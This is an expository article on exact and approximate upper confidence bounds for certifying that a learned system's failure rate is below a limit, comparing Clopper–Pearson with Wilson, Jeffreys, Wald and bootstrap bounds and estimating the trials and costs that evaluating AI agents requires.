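# Exact and approximate confidence bounds for certifying that a learned system rarely fails

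## What does a confidence bound promise, and what makes it exact?

A confidence bound is a number, calculated from a sample, that should lie on a known side of a true value with a probability fixed in advance. Engineers and regulators use such bounds when they cannot observe the true value itself, as with learned systems. A driving controller or a language model seldom comes with a proof of how it will behave, so a certifier runs it many times under the stated conditions of use and records the failures. The failure rate p is the probability that one trial, drawn as in those conditions, ends in failure. The certifier starts with a limit L that p must not exceed, a budget of n trials, and an acceptable probability of error α, commonly 5%.

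The observed share of failures does not settle the matter. Suppose the limit is 1% and the true failure rate is 2%. In 100 trials such a system will fail once or not at all about 40% of the time, so a certifier who simply compared the observed rate with the limit would pass it in four tests out of ten. She needs an allowance for luck, and an upper confidence bound provides one. It is a number U, calculated from the n results, that satisfies

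P(U ≥ p) ≥ 1 − α.

She certifies the system only if U ≤ L. A false certification is one where the true failure rate p is above the limit L. It can happen only when U is below p, which has probability at most α, so α caps the chance of false certification for any one unsafe system.

Coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which the bound holds. The miss rate is one minus coverage, the share in which U falls below the true failure rate. Statisticians call the promised share, 1 − α, the nominal coverage. Actual coverage may differ from it, and that difference causes most of the problems with confidence bounds.

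The probability in the formula comes from sampling trials, so it depends on how the certifier samples them. Certifiers usually assume that trials are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that they do not influence one another and all come from the same distribution. A thousand runs from the same ten prompts are not a thousand independent draws from the prompts users will type. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying controllers trained by trial and error, explicitly requires i.i.d. pass/fail outcomes for its guarantee. The standard forms of Student's t and the bootstrap also assume i.i.d. trials.

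### What the 95% refers to

The 95% in a 95% bound is a long-run property of the procedure that computes the bound, not the probability that this system's failure rate lies below the number on the certificate. The failure rate is a fixed fact about the system, and once the data are in, U is fixed too, so the bound either holds or it does not. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* draws this distinction between the random procedure and the interval that one run of it yields. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* adds that even the long-run 95% holds only if all the assumptions behind the calculation are correct. Calculating the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the limit also requires a prior distribution, which specifies how plausible the various failure rates were before testing.

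The loose reading is common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found published studies that presented it as a correct interpretation. A version also appears in AI evaluation. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) gives the example of a 95% interval from 87% to 91%, which "informs us, with high statistical confidence" that the true performance lies in that range. This sentence is harmless as a description of the method, but it misleads readers who take it as a claim about the product.

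Suppose 100 developers each submit a system whose failure rate is above the limit. If the bound's true miss rate is at most 5%, then on average at most five of these systems will be certified, and every one of those certificates will be false. The share of certified systems that are safe therefore depends on what developers submit, and the 95% confidence level does not measure it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical framework for AI regulation, accepts that a probability α of error always remains and argues that regulators and legal frameworks must explicitly allow for it.

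### Exact and approximate bounds

An exact bound, also called guaranteed, has coverage of at least the nominal level for every sample size and every distribution in a stated class. An approximate bound has coverage that approaches the nominal level only as the sample grows. *Tighter Confidence Intervals under Without Replacement Sampling via Empirical Rate Functions* (2026) compares the two for sampling without replacement. Intervals with a finite-sample guarantee are generally wider, and the user must know the range of the observations beforehand. Intervals based on the normal curve don't require that range, but their guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

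For any one distribution, the error of a good approximation shrinks as the sample size n increases. It does not shrink uniformly, so no sample size makes the approximation reliable for every distribution. However large n is, some distribution has harm so rare that the sample will probably contain none of it. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, define a method's coverage level as its lowest coverage over all distributions in a class. That class has to be restricted. They cite a 1956 proof by Bahadur and Savage that no interval of finite length can guarantee coverage of the mean for every distribution, so they assume values between 0 and 1.

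Pass/fail data are easier in this respect. If the trials are i.i.d., the number of failures follows the binomial distribution, as does the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, and the class is every p between 0 and 1. Thulin (2013) notes in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that this is unusual, since most statistical models only approximate the data they describe.

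Statisticians also use "exact" more narrowly, for intervals computed from the binomial distribution itself instead of from a normal approximation to it. Much of the medical literature, Thulin notes, reserves the word for a single method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, although several others carry the same guarantee. The word does not mean that coverage equals 95% exactly. A count of failures moves in whole steps, so the coverage of such an interval generally lies above the nominal level. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than “Exact” for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, averaged the coverage of the nominal 95% Clopper–Pearson interval over all values of p and found 98.0% with 15 trials and 96.5% with 100. A bound that covers more often than promised is conservative, and therefore wider than necessary. (Romano and Wolf apply "conservative" to any interval with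 guaranteed coverage, wasteful or not.)

Agresti and Coull object to the worst-case standard. They suspect that most practitioners understand 95% as average performance over the many problems they will meet, and by that standard a good approximation is better than an exact interval. This seems fair for someone who estimates proportions of every size. It is less persuasive for a certifier, because her systems mostly have failure rates close to zero, and an average over all values of p is a poor guide to how often her own bounds will be correct.

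In machine learning, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) make the same distinction under other names. Their paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, studies algorithms that use past data to propose a new policy, or rule for choosing actions. They call an algorithm safe if the probability that it returns a policy performing below a chosen baseline is at most δ, which corresponds to α. A semi-safe algorithm would be safe except that it makes a "false but reasonable assumption", for instance that the sample mean is normally distributed. Their own algorithm is safe when it uses a concentration inequality, a formula that limits how far a sample mean is likely to stray from the true mean, and semi-safe when it uses Student's t or the bootstrap. They also call individual policies safe, but warn that the word then describes our belief given the data and not the policy itself.

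In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the idea to machine learning in general. The user chooses a measure g of undesirable behaviour, with values above zero counting as unacceptable. An algorithm a, trained on data D, is Seldonian (after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*) if

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Only the data set is random here. If one drew many data sets and trained a model on each, at most about a share δ of the models would behave undesirably. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that the mean of many independent draws is exactly normal, when by the central limit theorem it is only approximately so. Both Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms may return "No Solution Found" when the data are insufficient, much as a certifier may decline to certify.

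Student's t is exact for normally distributed data, so a designer could relabel a quasi-Seldonian algorithm as Seldonian by declaring that it applies only to such data. In their 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues rule this out when real problems probably won't meet the condition. The same rule applies to calling a bound "exact", so the certifier should have reason to believe that her data belong to the stated class. She can confirm from the scoring rule that scores lie between 0 and 1, but no scoring rule guarantees that they are normally distributed.

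### Pass/fail results and severity scores

Some tests record only whether each trial failed, and the certifier then wants a bound on the failure probability p. Other tests give each trial a severity score, which measures harm such as money lost or the seriousness of an injury. These scores are usually zero and occasionally large, and the certifier wants a bound on their true mean μ, the expected harm per trial.

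A column chart of severity scores from 1,000 runs might show 990 runs at zero, nine at 10 and one at 910. These scores are skewed, meaning they have a long tail on one side. They are also heavy-tailed, meaning rare, very large values contribute much of the mean or variance. The average score is 1.0, but without the run at 910 it would be 0.09. A tester who stopped just before that run could have reported less than a tenth of the harm, with no sign in her data that the figure was too low.

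### Student's t and the bootstrap

The two most familiar approximate bounds for a mean take a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose ten runs have scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Ten runs are far too few for certification, but they make the steps easy to follow.

The sample mean is the total divided by the number of runs,

x̄ = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n,

here 1.0. It estimates μ. If the tester codes a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, the sample mean is the observed failure rate and μ is p, so methods for means apply to pass/fail data as well.

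The standard error estimates how much the sample mean would vary from one experiment to the next. One first computes the sample standard deviation, s = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²/(n − 1)), and then divides by the square root of the sample size:

SE = s/√n.

In the example s is 1.49 and the standard error is 0.47. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many runs.

Student's t bound adds a multiple of the standard error to the mean:

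U = x̄ + t × s/√n,

where t is the value that a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − α. For a 95% bound the normal curve would give a multiplier of 1.645. With ten runs the t distribution gives 1.833, so U is 1.86. The larger multiplier makes up for the fact that s is itself only an estimate, and a poor one in small samples. This was the problem that Student, in *The Probable Error of a Mean*, solved in 1908. ("Student" was the pen name of William Gosset.) His solution assumes normal data. He conceded that his conclusions were "not strictly applicable" to populations known to be otherwise, though he thought that only a very extreme departure would lead to serious error.

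The bootstrap, which Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced, replaces the assumed curve with resampling. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives the recipe for the percentile version. Draw n values from the data with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all. Compute the mean of this resample, and repeat the process perhaps 10,000 times. For a one-sided bound, sort the resampled means and take

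U = the value that a share 1 − α of the resampled means do not exceed.

With the ten scores above, the 95% bound is 1.8, slightly below the t bound. Hesterberg calls the percentile interval "quick-and-dirty" and warns that it is too short in small samples. Extra resamples reduce simulation noise but add no information about the system, because every resample reuses the same ten runs.

### Why only the upper side matters, and what a miss costs

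Research papers usually report two-sided intervals because an estimate can err in either direction and readers care about both. A certifier has little use for the lower end, because nobody is harmed if she doesn't know that the true failure rate is far below the limit. She therefore assigns all of α to the risk that the upper bound falls below the true rate. An ordinary two-sided 95% interval puts half of α on each side, so its upper end is nominally a 97.5% bound, and the upper end of a 90% interval serves as a 95% bound.

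A miss also does more harm here than in a research comparison. If an interval for the difference between two training methods misses the truth, another team may find the error when it repeats the experiment. But once a system is certified, testing tends to stop and people start using it. Suppose the certified limit is one failure in 10,000, the true rate is one in 1,000, and people use the system a million times a day. The certificate implies at most about 100 failures a day, but about 1,000 occur. Errors can also spread from one calculation to another. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which combines bounds for single tasks into certificates for a whole distribution of tasks, warns that building on normal approximations may make the resulting guarantee unsound.

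There is also a case for approximate bounds. Thomas and colleagues (2019) observe that t and bootstrap bounds are still common in the sciences, including high-risk medical research, and that exact bounds may need an impractical amount of data for some problems. *Bounding the Black Box* concedes that a conservative bound may force developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. These drawbacks are real, but a refusal to certify is visible at once and further trials can often reverse it, whereas a false certification may stay hidden until failures accumulate in use.

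## How many trials does it take to certify a rare pass/fail failure rate?

For a pass/fail test, the binomial distribution alone gives an exact bound. Clopper and Pearson (1934) worked out the method in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* and published charts for finding the limits and planning sample sizes. Thulin writes that theirs is still by far the most widely used exact interval, and that some regulatory authorities insist on exact intervals.

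### The Clopper–Pearson bound

Suppose n independent trials produce k failures. If the failure rate were p, the probability of a result at least this good, meaning k failures or fewer, would be

F(k; n, p) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. A higher failure rate makes a low count less likely, so F should fall as p rises. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, prove that it does by differentiating the sum. Nearly all the terms cancel, leaving −n C(n − 1, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ᵏ, which is negative for every p between 0 and 1. As long as at least one trial succeeded, F falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0 at p = 1, and it equals α at exactly one failure rate. That rate is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound U:

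F(k; n, U) = α.

If the true failure rate were above the upper bound U, the probability of seeing so few failures would be less than α. With one failure in 100 trials, the 95% bound is about 4.7%, well above the observed rate of 1%. If every trial fails, U is 1.

To see why the bound is exact, fix the true rate p. The bound falls below p only when the observed count K is so low that F(K; n, p) is less than α. Let c be the highest such count. The bound then falls below p only when K is c or lower, which has probability F(c; n, p), and this is less than α by the choice of c. The argument holds for every n and p.

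The certifier can decide without calculating U. Because F falls as p rises, U ≤ L exactly when F(k; n, L) ≤ α. She can therefore calculate the probability that a system with failure rate L would fail k or fewer times in n trials, and certify if it is α or less. For a given n, this rule sets a maximum number of failures, which she can write down before the test starts.

### When nothing fails

With no failures the sum has only one term, (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that n trials in a row succeed. Setting it equal to α gives

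(1 − U)ⁿ = α, so U = 1 − α^(1/n).

When U is small, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so the bound is roughly ln(1/α)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever they read of a zero complication rate, and recommended it for more than 30 patients. At 30 clean trials, the rule gives 10% and the exact formula 9.5%. At 100, they give 3% and 2.95%. The rule always gives a higher bound than the exact formula, so a certifier who uses it loses a little precision but never claims a lower failure rate than the exact bound supports.

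Statistical software may report a larger number, about 3.7/n, because it gives the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. After zero failures, the lower limit is zero and the true rate cannot be negative, so the interval has 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. Using that upper end to certify a limit of one in 1,000 would take 3,688 trials without a failure, when 2,995 are enough for 95% confidence.

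Solving the same equation for n gives the number of clean trials that a limit L requires:

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − L), or roughly ln(1/α)/L.

| Limit on the failure rate | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 3.0 billion | about 4.6 billion | about 6.9 billion |

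The number of trials required depends far more on the failure-rate limit than on the confidence level. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence cuts the permitted miss rate α by a factor of 50 but takes only 2.3 times as many trials, because the requirement grows with ln(1/α). Cutting the failure-rate limit by the same factor takes about 50 times as many. High confidence can therefore make a modest result look impressive. For example, 688 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1% with 99.9% confidence, or below 0.43% with 95% confidence.

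*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, uses the 99% level and requires 44 event-free episodes to support a limit of 10%, 90 for 5%, 228 for 2% and 459 for 1%. Tests of this size are practical for many agents. At the other end of the table, three billion trials would take about 95 years at one per second.

If a system's failure rate is exactly the limit, n is also the number of trials that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, point out that a fault affecting one input in 10,000 may take many thousands of runs to appear even once. A deliberate search may find the fault sooner, but they note that an authority cannot use the result, whether or not it includes a failure, to determine how often the program fails in use. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) treats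 plain sampling as computationally infeasible for rare failures of language models and concentrates instead on the inputs where failures cluster.

### Allowing for a failure

A zero-failure plan needs the fewest trials, but a single failure is enough to fail it. For a limit of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, a zero-failure plan needs 2,995 trials, a plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740, and a plan that allows two needs about 6,290. Each of these two allowed failures adds somewhat more than half of the zero-failure number.

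Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, tested whether a small language model could read every event in a long stream correctly. Each trial was a window of about 43,700 events, and Lee wanted 95% confidence that at least 99% of windows pass. The model passed all 299 windows, which put the lower bound on its pass rate at 99.003%, just above the target. On a new machine with 299 new windows, it passed 298, and the bound fell to 98.4%. Lee then planned a separate test of 473 windows, enough to meet the target with one failure, and the model passed 472.

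The two verdicts can differ even if the model has not changed. A model that fails on one window in 500, well inside the limit, has only a 55% chance of getting through 299 windows without a failure, but a 76% chance of passing the 473-window test.

Lee fixed the larger sample size before running it. The promised error rate holds only if the certifier sets both the number of trials and the number of tolerated failures in advance. Suppose a certifier plans 2,995 trials with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and continues to 4,742 trials, passing the system if it doesn't fail again. A system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

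### When a clean record is weak evidence

A system with true failure rate p completes n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is above the limit and the certifier passes every system that has no failures, this is the probability of false certification. With 2,995 trials and a limit of one in 1,000, that probability is about 5% for a system barely over the limit and 0.25% for a system that fails at twice the limit.

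With too few trials, a system that sometimes fails can be very likely to pass them all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that try to elicit harmful answers. A model that gives a harmful answer to one such prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving none on the whole set. Anyone who takes a clean record as proof that the rate is below one in 1,000 will therefore be wrong about most models with that failure rate.

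Using the Clopper–Pearson bound avoids this mistake. For zero failures in 520 trials, the bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174, which is well above a true rate of one in 1,000. The error comes from claiming a stricter limit than 520 trials can support. Even the largest of the eight public suites that Kaur examined, with 2,100 prompts, is too small to certify a rate of one in 1,000.

Kaur also calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts is 77% as likely to get through 520 prompts with no failures as a model that fails half as often, so a test of that size is weak evidence for the lower rate. The test would need about 4,600 prompts for a result with no failures to be ten times as likely from the better model.

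### The chance that a good system passes

The test sizes calculated so far limit the chance of certifying a bad system, but a zero-failure test will also often reject a good one. A system that fails at half the permitted rate of one in 1,000 has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. Even at a tenth of the permitted rate, the chance is 74%, so the test would reject about one in four such systems.

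More trials help only if the plan also allows some failures. The next table uses the same limit of one in 1,000 and the same 95% confidence.

| Failures tolerated | Trials | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 39% | 97% |
| 12 | about 19,440 | 82% | over 99.9% |

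Planning for the minimum number of trials, with no failures allowed, thus makes sense only if the system's failure rate is far below the limit. If a developer expects a rate one tenth of the limit, it is probably worth running the extra 1,750 trials needed to allow one failure. A developer whose system fails at half the limit needs more than six times the minimum number of trials to have a good chance of certifying it.

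Priye and colleagues call this chance the availability of a certificate. They study systems that act only when a confidence score is high enough and otherwise defer, for instance an agent that hands a doubtful tool call to a human. For such a system a failure is a wrong action among those it takes. The calculation has two steps. Find the largest count c for which F(c; n, L) ≤ α, which is the number of failures the test can tolerate. Then, for a system with true failure rate r, the chance of passing is

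F(c; n, r).

Statisticians have long used this calculation to plan binomial tests, as Priye and colleagues acknowledge. They contribute by treating availability as something to design for and measuring what reduces it. One factor is the number of separate certificates. A developer who wants a guarantee for each tool or patient group, with at most a 5% chance that any of them is wrong, must divide the 5% among them. If the limit is 10% and the true error rate is 5%, an 80% chance of certifying a given group requires 179 examples when there is only one group, 450 per group when there are 50, and 600 per group when there are 500. The requirement per group grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the number of groups, but the total grows quickly.

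The gap between the true error rate and the limit has a much larger effect. With 50 groups and a 10% limit, raising the true error rate from 5% to 9% raises the requirement from 450 to 13,407 examples per group, because the test then has to distinguish 9% from 10%. As a rule of thumb, halving the gap quadruples the number of trials needed.

This planning requires a guess at r, which the test is meant to measure. In simulations, Priye and colleagues used a planner that merged groups to certify as much of the system's traffic as possible. Given the true error rates, the planner certified 15.7 percentage points more traffic than a simple rule that balanced the groups by size. With error rates estimated from limited data, the advantage shrank to 0.5 points. A certifier's forecast of passing is likely to be similarly sensitive to errors in r, and a small pilot study will not estimate a rare failure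 rate precisely.

Other recent simulations also show that a valid procedure can often fail to issue a certificate. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) tests a method for certifying programs that check a language model's reasoning. In one setting with 154 calibration problems, the method issued a certificate in 56% of the simulated samples, and 0.3% of the certificates were wrong.

Certificates are also less trustworthy when good systems are unlikely to pass. Suppose half of the submitted systems fail slightly more often than the limit allows and the other half fail at half the limit. If the test has 2,995 trials and allows no failures, 5% of the bad systems and 22% of the good ones pass, so about 18% of the certificates are false. If it has 19,440 trials and allows 12 failures, 5% of the bad systems still pass, but 82% of the good ones do, so about 6% of the certificates are false. *Certified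 Safety Curation* (2026), which selects data for training systems to act safely, accordingly reports how often it issues a certificate and how often those certificates are wrong, and calls the certification rate "itself a trust signal".

### When one trial takes an hour

A few thousand trials are cheap when each is a short prompt with an automatic score. Lee's 473 windows took 54 minutes on one graphics card and cost 63 cents. Agent tasks can cost far more. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on long technical tasks and found that each task took 94 minutes and cost $48.41 on average. At that price, 299 trials would cost about $14,500 and 2,995 would cost about $145,000. With GPT-6 Astra, the strongest and most expensive model in the comparison at $397 per task, the same numbers of trials would cost about $119,000 and $1.2 million.

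These estimates use list prices without discounts for repeated text, so actual bills may be lower. A system good enough to certify might also cost less per trial, because success ends a run early. GPT-6 Astra used an average of $101 on tasks it solved and $664 on tasks it did not. Even at $101 per trial, 2,995 trials would cost about $300,000, and certifying a failure rate below one in 10,000 would cost about $3 million.

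Researchers run thousands of agent trials but usually divide them among many questions. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Those runs were spread across nine models and nine benchmarks, or about 268 for each pairing, fewer than the 299 needed for a 1% limit. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can control their own running time, made 3,442 attempts in its main experiment and cost about $93,000 in all. Cost limited it to three agents. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the evaluation group METR allowed six models up to $10,000 per run on a research task. If every run used its full allowance, 299 runs would cost about $3 million.

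Many evaluators respond by running very few trials, but ten runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, reanalyse a 2024 test in which two Gemini models failed a dangerous task ten times at each of its four stages. Here the certifier wants the agent's success to be rare. Because the agent must pass all four stages, the stages together support a much lower bound on its success rate than any one of them, provided that the test conditions match those of real use. At 97.5% confidence, the 40 runs bound the agent's chance of finishing the task below 1% for up to 185 attempts at individual stages if every failure sends it back to the start, but for only ten attempts if it keeps its progress.

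Shortening each trial saves money but may change what the trial measures. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that a fixed budget runs out first on the longest tasks, so an agent may fail only because it needed more computation. In a test for dangerous abilities, such a run would count as a clean trial.

Expert judgment is even harder to scale. At one hour per judgment, 299 trials take an expert seven or eight working weeks, and 2,995 take about a year and a half. An automated judge that agreed with the experts would save this time. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to build one for freelance projects. After tuning on older models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, it accepted 18.8% and the humans 8.3%. A certifier who used such a judge would count many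 failures as passes. If a judge catches only half of all failures, a run with no detected failures bounds only the rate of failures it can catch, so she needs about twice as many trials to establish the same bound on the total failure rate. She also needs human judgments to estimate what share it catches, and needs new ones when a new model fails in new ways.

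## Are approximate intervals good enough when failures are simply counted?

Any statistics package can compute the exact bound on a failure rate, so convenience is no longer a reason to approximate. Many statisticians still recommend approximate intervals for proportions, and evaluators of language models often use them. The statisticians' recommendations are based mostly on comparisons in which failures are fairly common. A certifier hopes to see few failures or none, and the methods give very different results in that range.

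### How the approximate intervals work

Suppose n trials produce k failures, so that the observed failure rate is p̂ = k/n. The Wald interval, the one in most introductory textbooks, treats p̂ as normally distributed and estimates its standard error from the data. Its one-sided upper bound is

U = p̂ + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence.

The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, also relies on the normal curve but does not estimate the standard error from the data. Instead, one takes each candidate failure rate p, calculates the standard error that p itself implies, √(p(1 − p)/n), and keeps p if the observed rate is at most z of these standard errors below it. The largest p that survives is the upper bound. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

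U = [p̂ + z²/2n + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

Agresti and Coull wanted an interval that was easier to teach. For a two-sided 95% interval, they add two imaginary failures and two imaginary successes to the data and then apply the Wald formula. The general version adds z²/2 of each.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, with a prior density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. After k failures in n trials, the updated distribution of p is a beta distribution with parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½, and U is its 95th percentile. The percentile bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, works on passes and failures without modification.

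### A clean sheet under each method

If nothing fails, p̂ and the Wald standard error are both zero, so U = 0 however many trials the certifier ran. The bootstrap gives the same bound, because every resample of a list of passes contains only passes. A certifier who took either bound literally would certify any system after one successful trial.

The other methods give a positive bound. With p̂ = 0, the Wilson formula reduces to

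U = z²/(n + z²).

For 95% confidence z² is 2.706, so certifying a limit of one in 1,000 requires n ≥ 2.706 × 999, or 2,703 trials without a failure. A system whose failure rate is at or just above the limit has a chance of 0.999²⁷⁰³, or about 6.7%, of completing that many trials without a failure. The Jeffreys bound is roughly 1.92/n, so it requires 1,920 trials, and the same system's chance of completing them without a failure is 0.999¹⁹²⁰, or about 14.6%.

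| Method | Upper bound after n clean trials | Clean trials needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | Chance that a system just above the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Jeffreys | about 1.92/n | 1,920 | 14.6% |
| Wilson | about 2.71/n | 2,703 | 6.7% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | about 3.00/n | 2,995 | 5.0% |
| Agresti–Coull | about 3.27/n | 3,263 | 3.8% |

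If 100 developers each submitted a system barely over the limit, a certifier using the Jeffreys bound would pass about 15 of them instead of five. The method needs few trials because its prior puts more weight on very low failure rates. Before any testing, the prior assigns a 2% probability to a rate below one in 1,000, twenty times as much as a uniform prior does.

The error persists under a stricter limit. For a limit of one in a million, Wilson requires about 2.7 million clean trials, and a system at the limit still has a 6.7% chance of passing. The error shrinks only when the plan allows more failures. If the certifier tolerates one failure, a system at the limit passes 6.2% of the time with Wilson and 9.9% with Jeffreys. With 12 failures tolerated, these rates fall to 5.5% and 6.5%. For rare events, the quality of these approximations depends much more on the number of failures than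 on the number of trials.

The direction of Wilson's error also depends on the confidence level. At 99% confidence, the Wilson bound requires 5,407 trials without a failure, about 800 more than the 4,603 required by the exact bound.

### A few failures do not rescue the Wald interval

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the Wald interval covers the true rate. When the true failure rate is 0.5%, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. It rises again to 94.8% at 953 trials and falls to 85.2% at 954.

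One extra trial can do this because the failure count moves in whole steps. The upper end of the interval is just above 0.5% after one failure in 591 trials and just below it after one failure in 592, so every experiment with a single failure now misses the true rate. An experiment of that size has a 20% chance of producing one failure or none, so nearly all the misses are the dangerous kind, with the upper end below the true rate.

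Textbooks try to exclude such cases with rules of thumb. Brown and colleagues collected the rules in 11 popular texts. A typical rule is to use the Wald interval only when np and n(1 − p) are both at least 5, or at least 10. A user cannot check this without knowing p. Even if she knew it, the worst-case coverage of a nominal 95% interval under the stricter threshold of 10 is at most 92.6% in the limit of large samples.

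### The case for approximation

Agresti and Coull averaged coverage over all values of p and found that Wilson's was closer to the intended 95% than Wald's. With five trials, Wilson's average was 95.5% and Wald's was 64.1%. With 100 trials, the averages were 95.1% and 92.2%. The exact interval's coverage was too high. At 100 trials, Wilson's coverage was closer to 95% than the exact interval's for 96% of the range of p, and it fell below 90% for only 0.2%.

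Approximate intervals suit a reader who sees many proportions across many studies. They are correct about as often as she expects and usually shorter than exact intervals, so she learns more from the same data. Overlong intervals can lead a researcher to miss a real difference or pay for a larger study than the question needs. Brown and colleagues therefore call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and a poor choice for practical use, unless the user demands strict adherence to the nominal level. They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials and the Agresti–Coull interval for more, mainly because it is simple.

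In their companion paper, *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) gave a theoretical basis for the same preferences. They found that several of the better intervals are shorter on average than Wald's, except when p is near 0 or 1.

Wilson's worst case is also less of a problem for certification than its low coverage suggests. At some very small failure rates, the two-sided 95% interval contains the true rate only 83.8% of the time, and Agresti and Coull show that this minimum does not improve with sample size. Coverage is low at those rates because a single failure lifts the lower limit above the true rate. The interval then makes the system look worse than it is, an error that would not lead anyone to certify an unsafe system.

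### Why a certifier needs the guarantee

These averages hardly reflect rates near zero, because if p is uniform between 0 and 1, only 0.1% of its values lie below 0.001. Agresti and Coull also tried a distribution concentrated on low rates, with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5%, but it gives rates below 0.001 a probability of less than one in a million. An interval could therefore fail at every rate below 0.001 and still have an excellent average.

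A certifier is also judging a single system with one unknown failure rate p. If p is just above the limit, the system has a 14.6% chance of passing under the Jeffreys bound, and good coverage at a failure rate of 30% does not reduce that chance. Developers may also stop improving a system once they expect it to pass, which would put many submissions close to the limit.

Brown and colleagues, who favor approximate intervals, found that the coverage of the Jeffreys interval drops sharply when the true failure rate is near 0 or 1. To fix this, they proposed a modified interval that replaces the Jeffreys upper limit with the exact one when there are no failures.

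Several statisticians raised the broader objection in comments printed with the same paper. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta rejected the idea that covering too often is as bad as covering too rarely. They also questioned how much longer the guarantee makes intervals. Newer guaranteed intervals are less conservative than Clopper–Pearson, and with 25 trials theirs were shorter on average than Wilson's when p was below 10%.

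These newer intervals are narrower because they divide α more efficiently between the two ends. A certifier has already put all of α on the upper side, where the Clopper–Pearson bound cannot be lowered without losing its guarantee. The criticism that it is wasteful therefore has little force for one-sided bounds. Suppose another rule, whose bound never falls as failures increase, gives a smaller upper bound than Clopper–Pearson after k failures. If the true failure rate lies between the two bounds, the other rule's bound is too low whenever k or fewer failures occur. Because the true rate is below the Clopper–Pearson bound, this happens with probability greater than α, so the other rule does not guarantee 1 − α coverage.

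The exact bound covers too often at some failure rates. With 4,000 trials and a limit of one in 1,000, for example, the certifier can allow no failures, and a system at the limit passes only 1.8% of the time. She can avoid this by choosing a better sample size, such as 2,995 trials, with which the same system passes 5.0% of the time.

To get the guarantee, she must run 292 more clean trials than Wilson requires and 1,075 more than Jeffreys. At about $48 per trial, the average for the long agent tasks discussed earlier, the extra trials cost roughly $14,000 or $52,000. If that is too much, she can run fewer trials and report the higher error rate. When no trial fails, each of these methods amounts to a choice of α. Wilson's 2,703 clean trials, for example, support a limit of one in 1,000 with an exact error rate of 6.7%, and the certificate can state that rate instead of calling the result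 a 95% bound.

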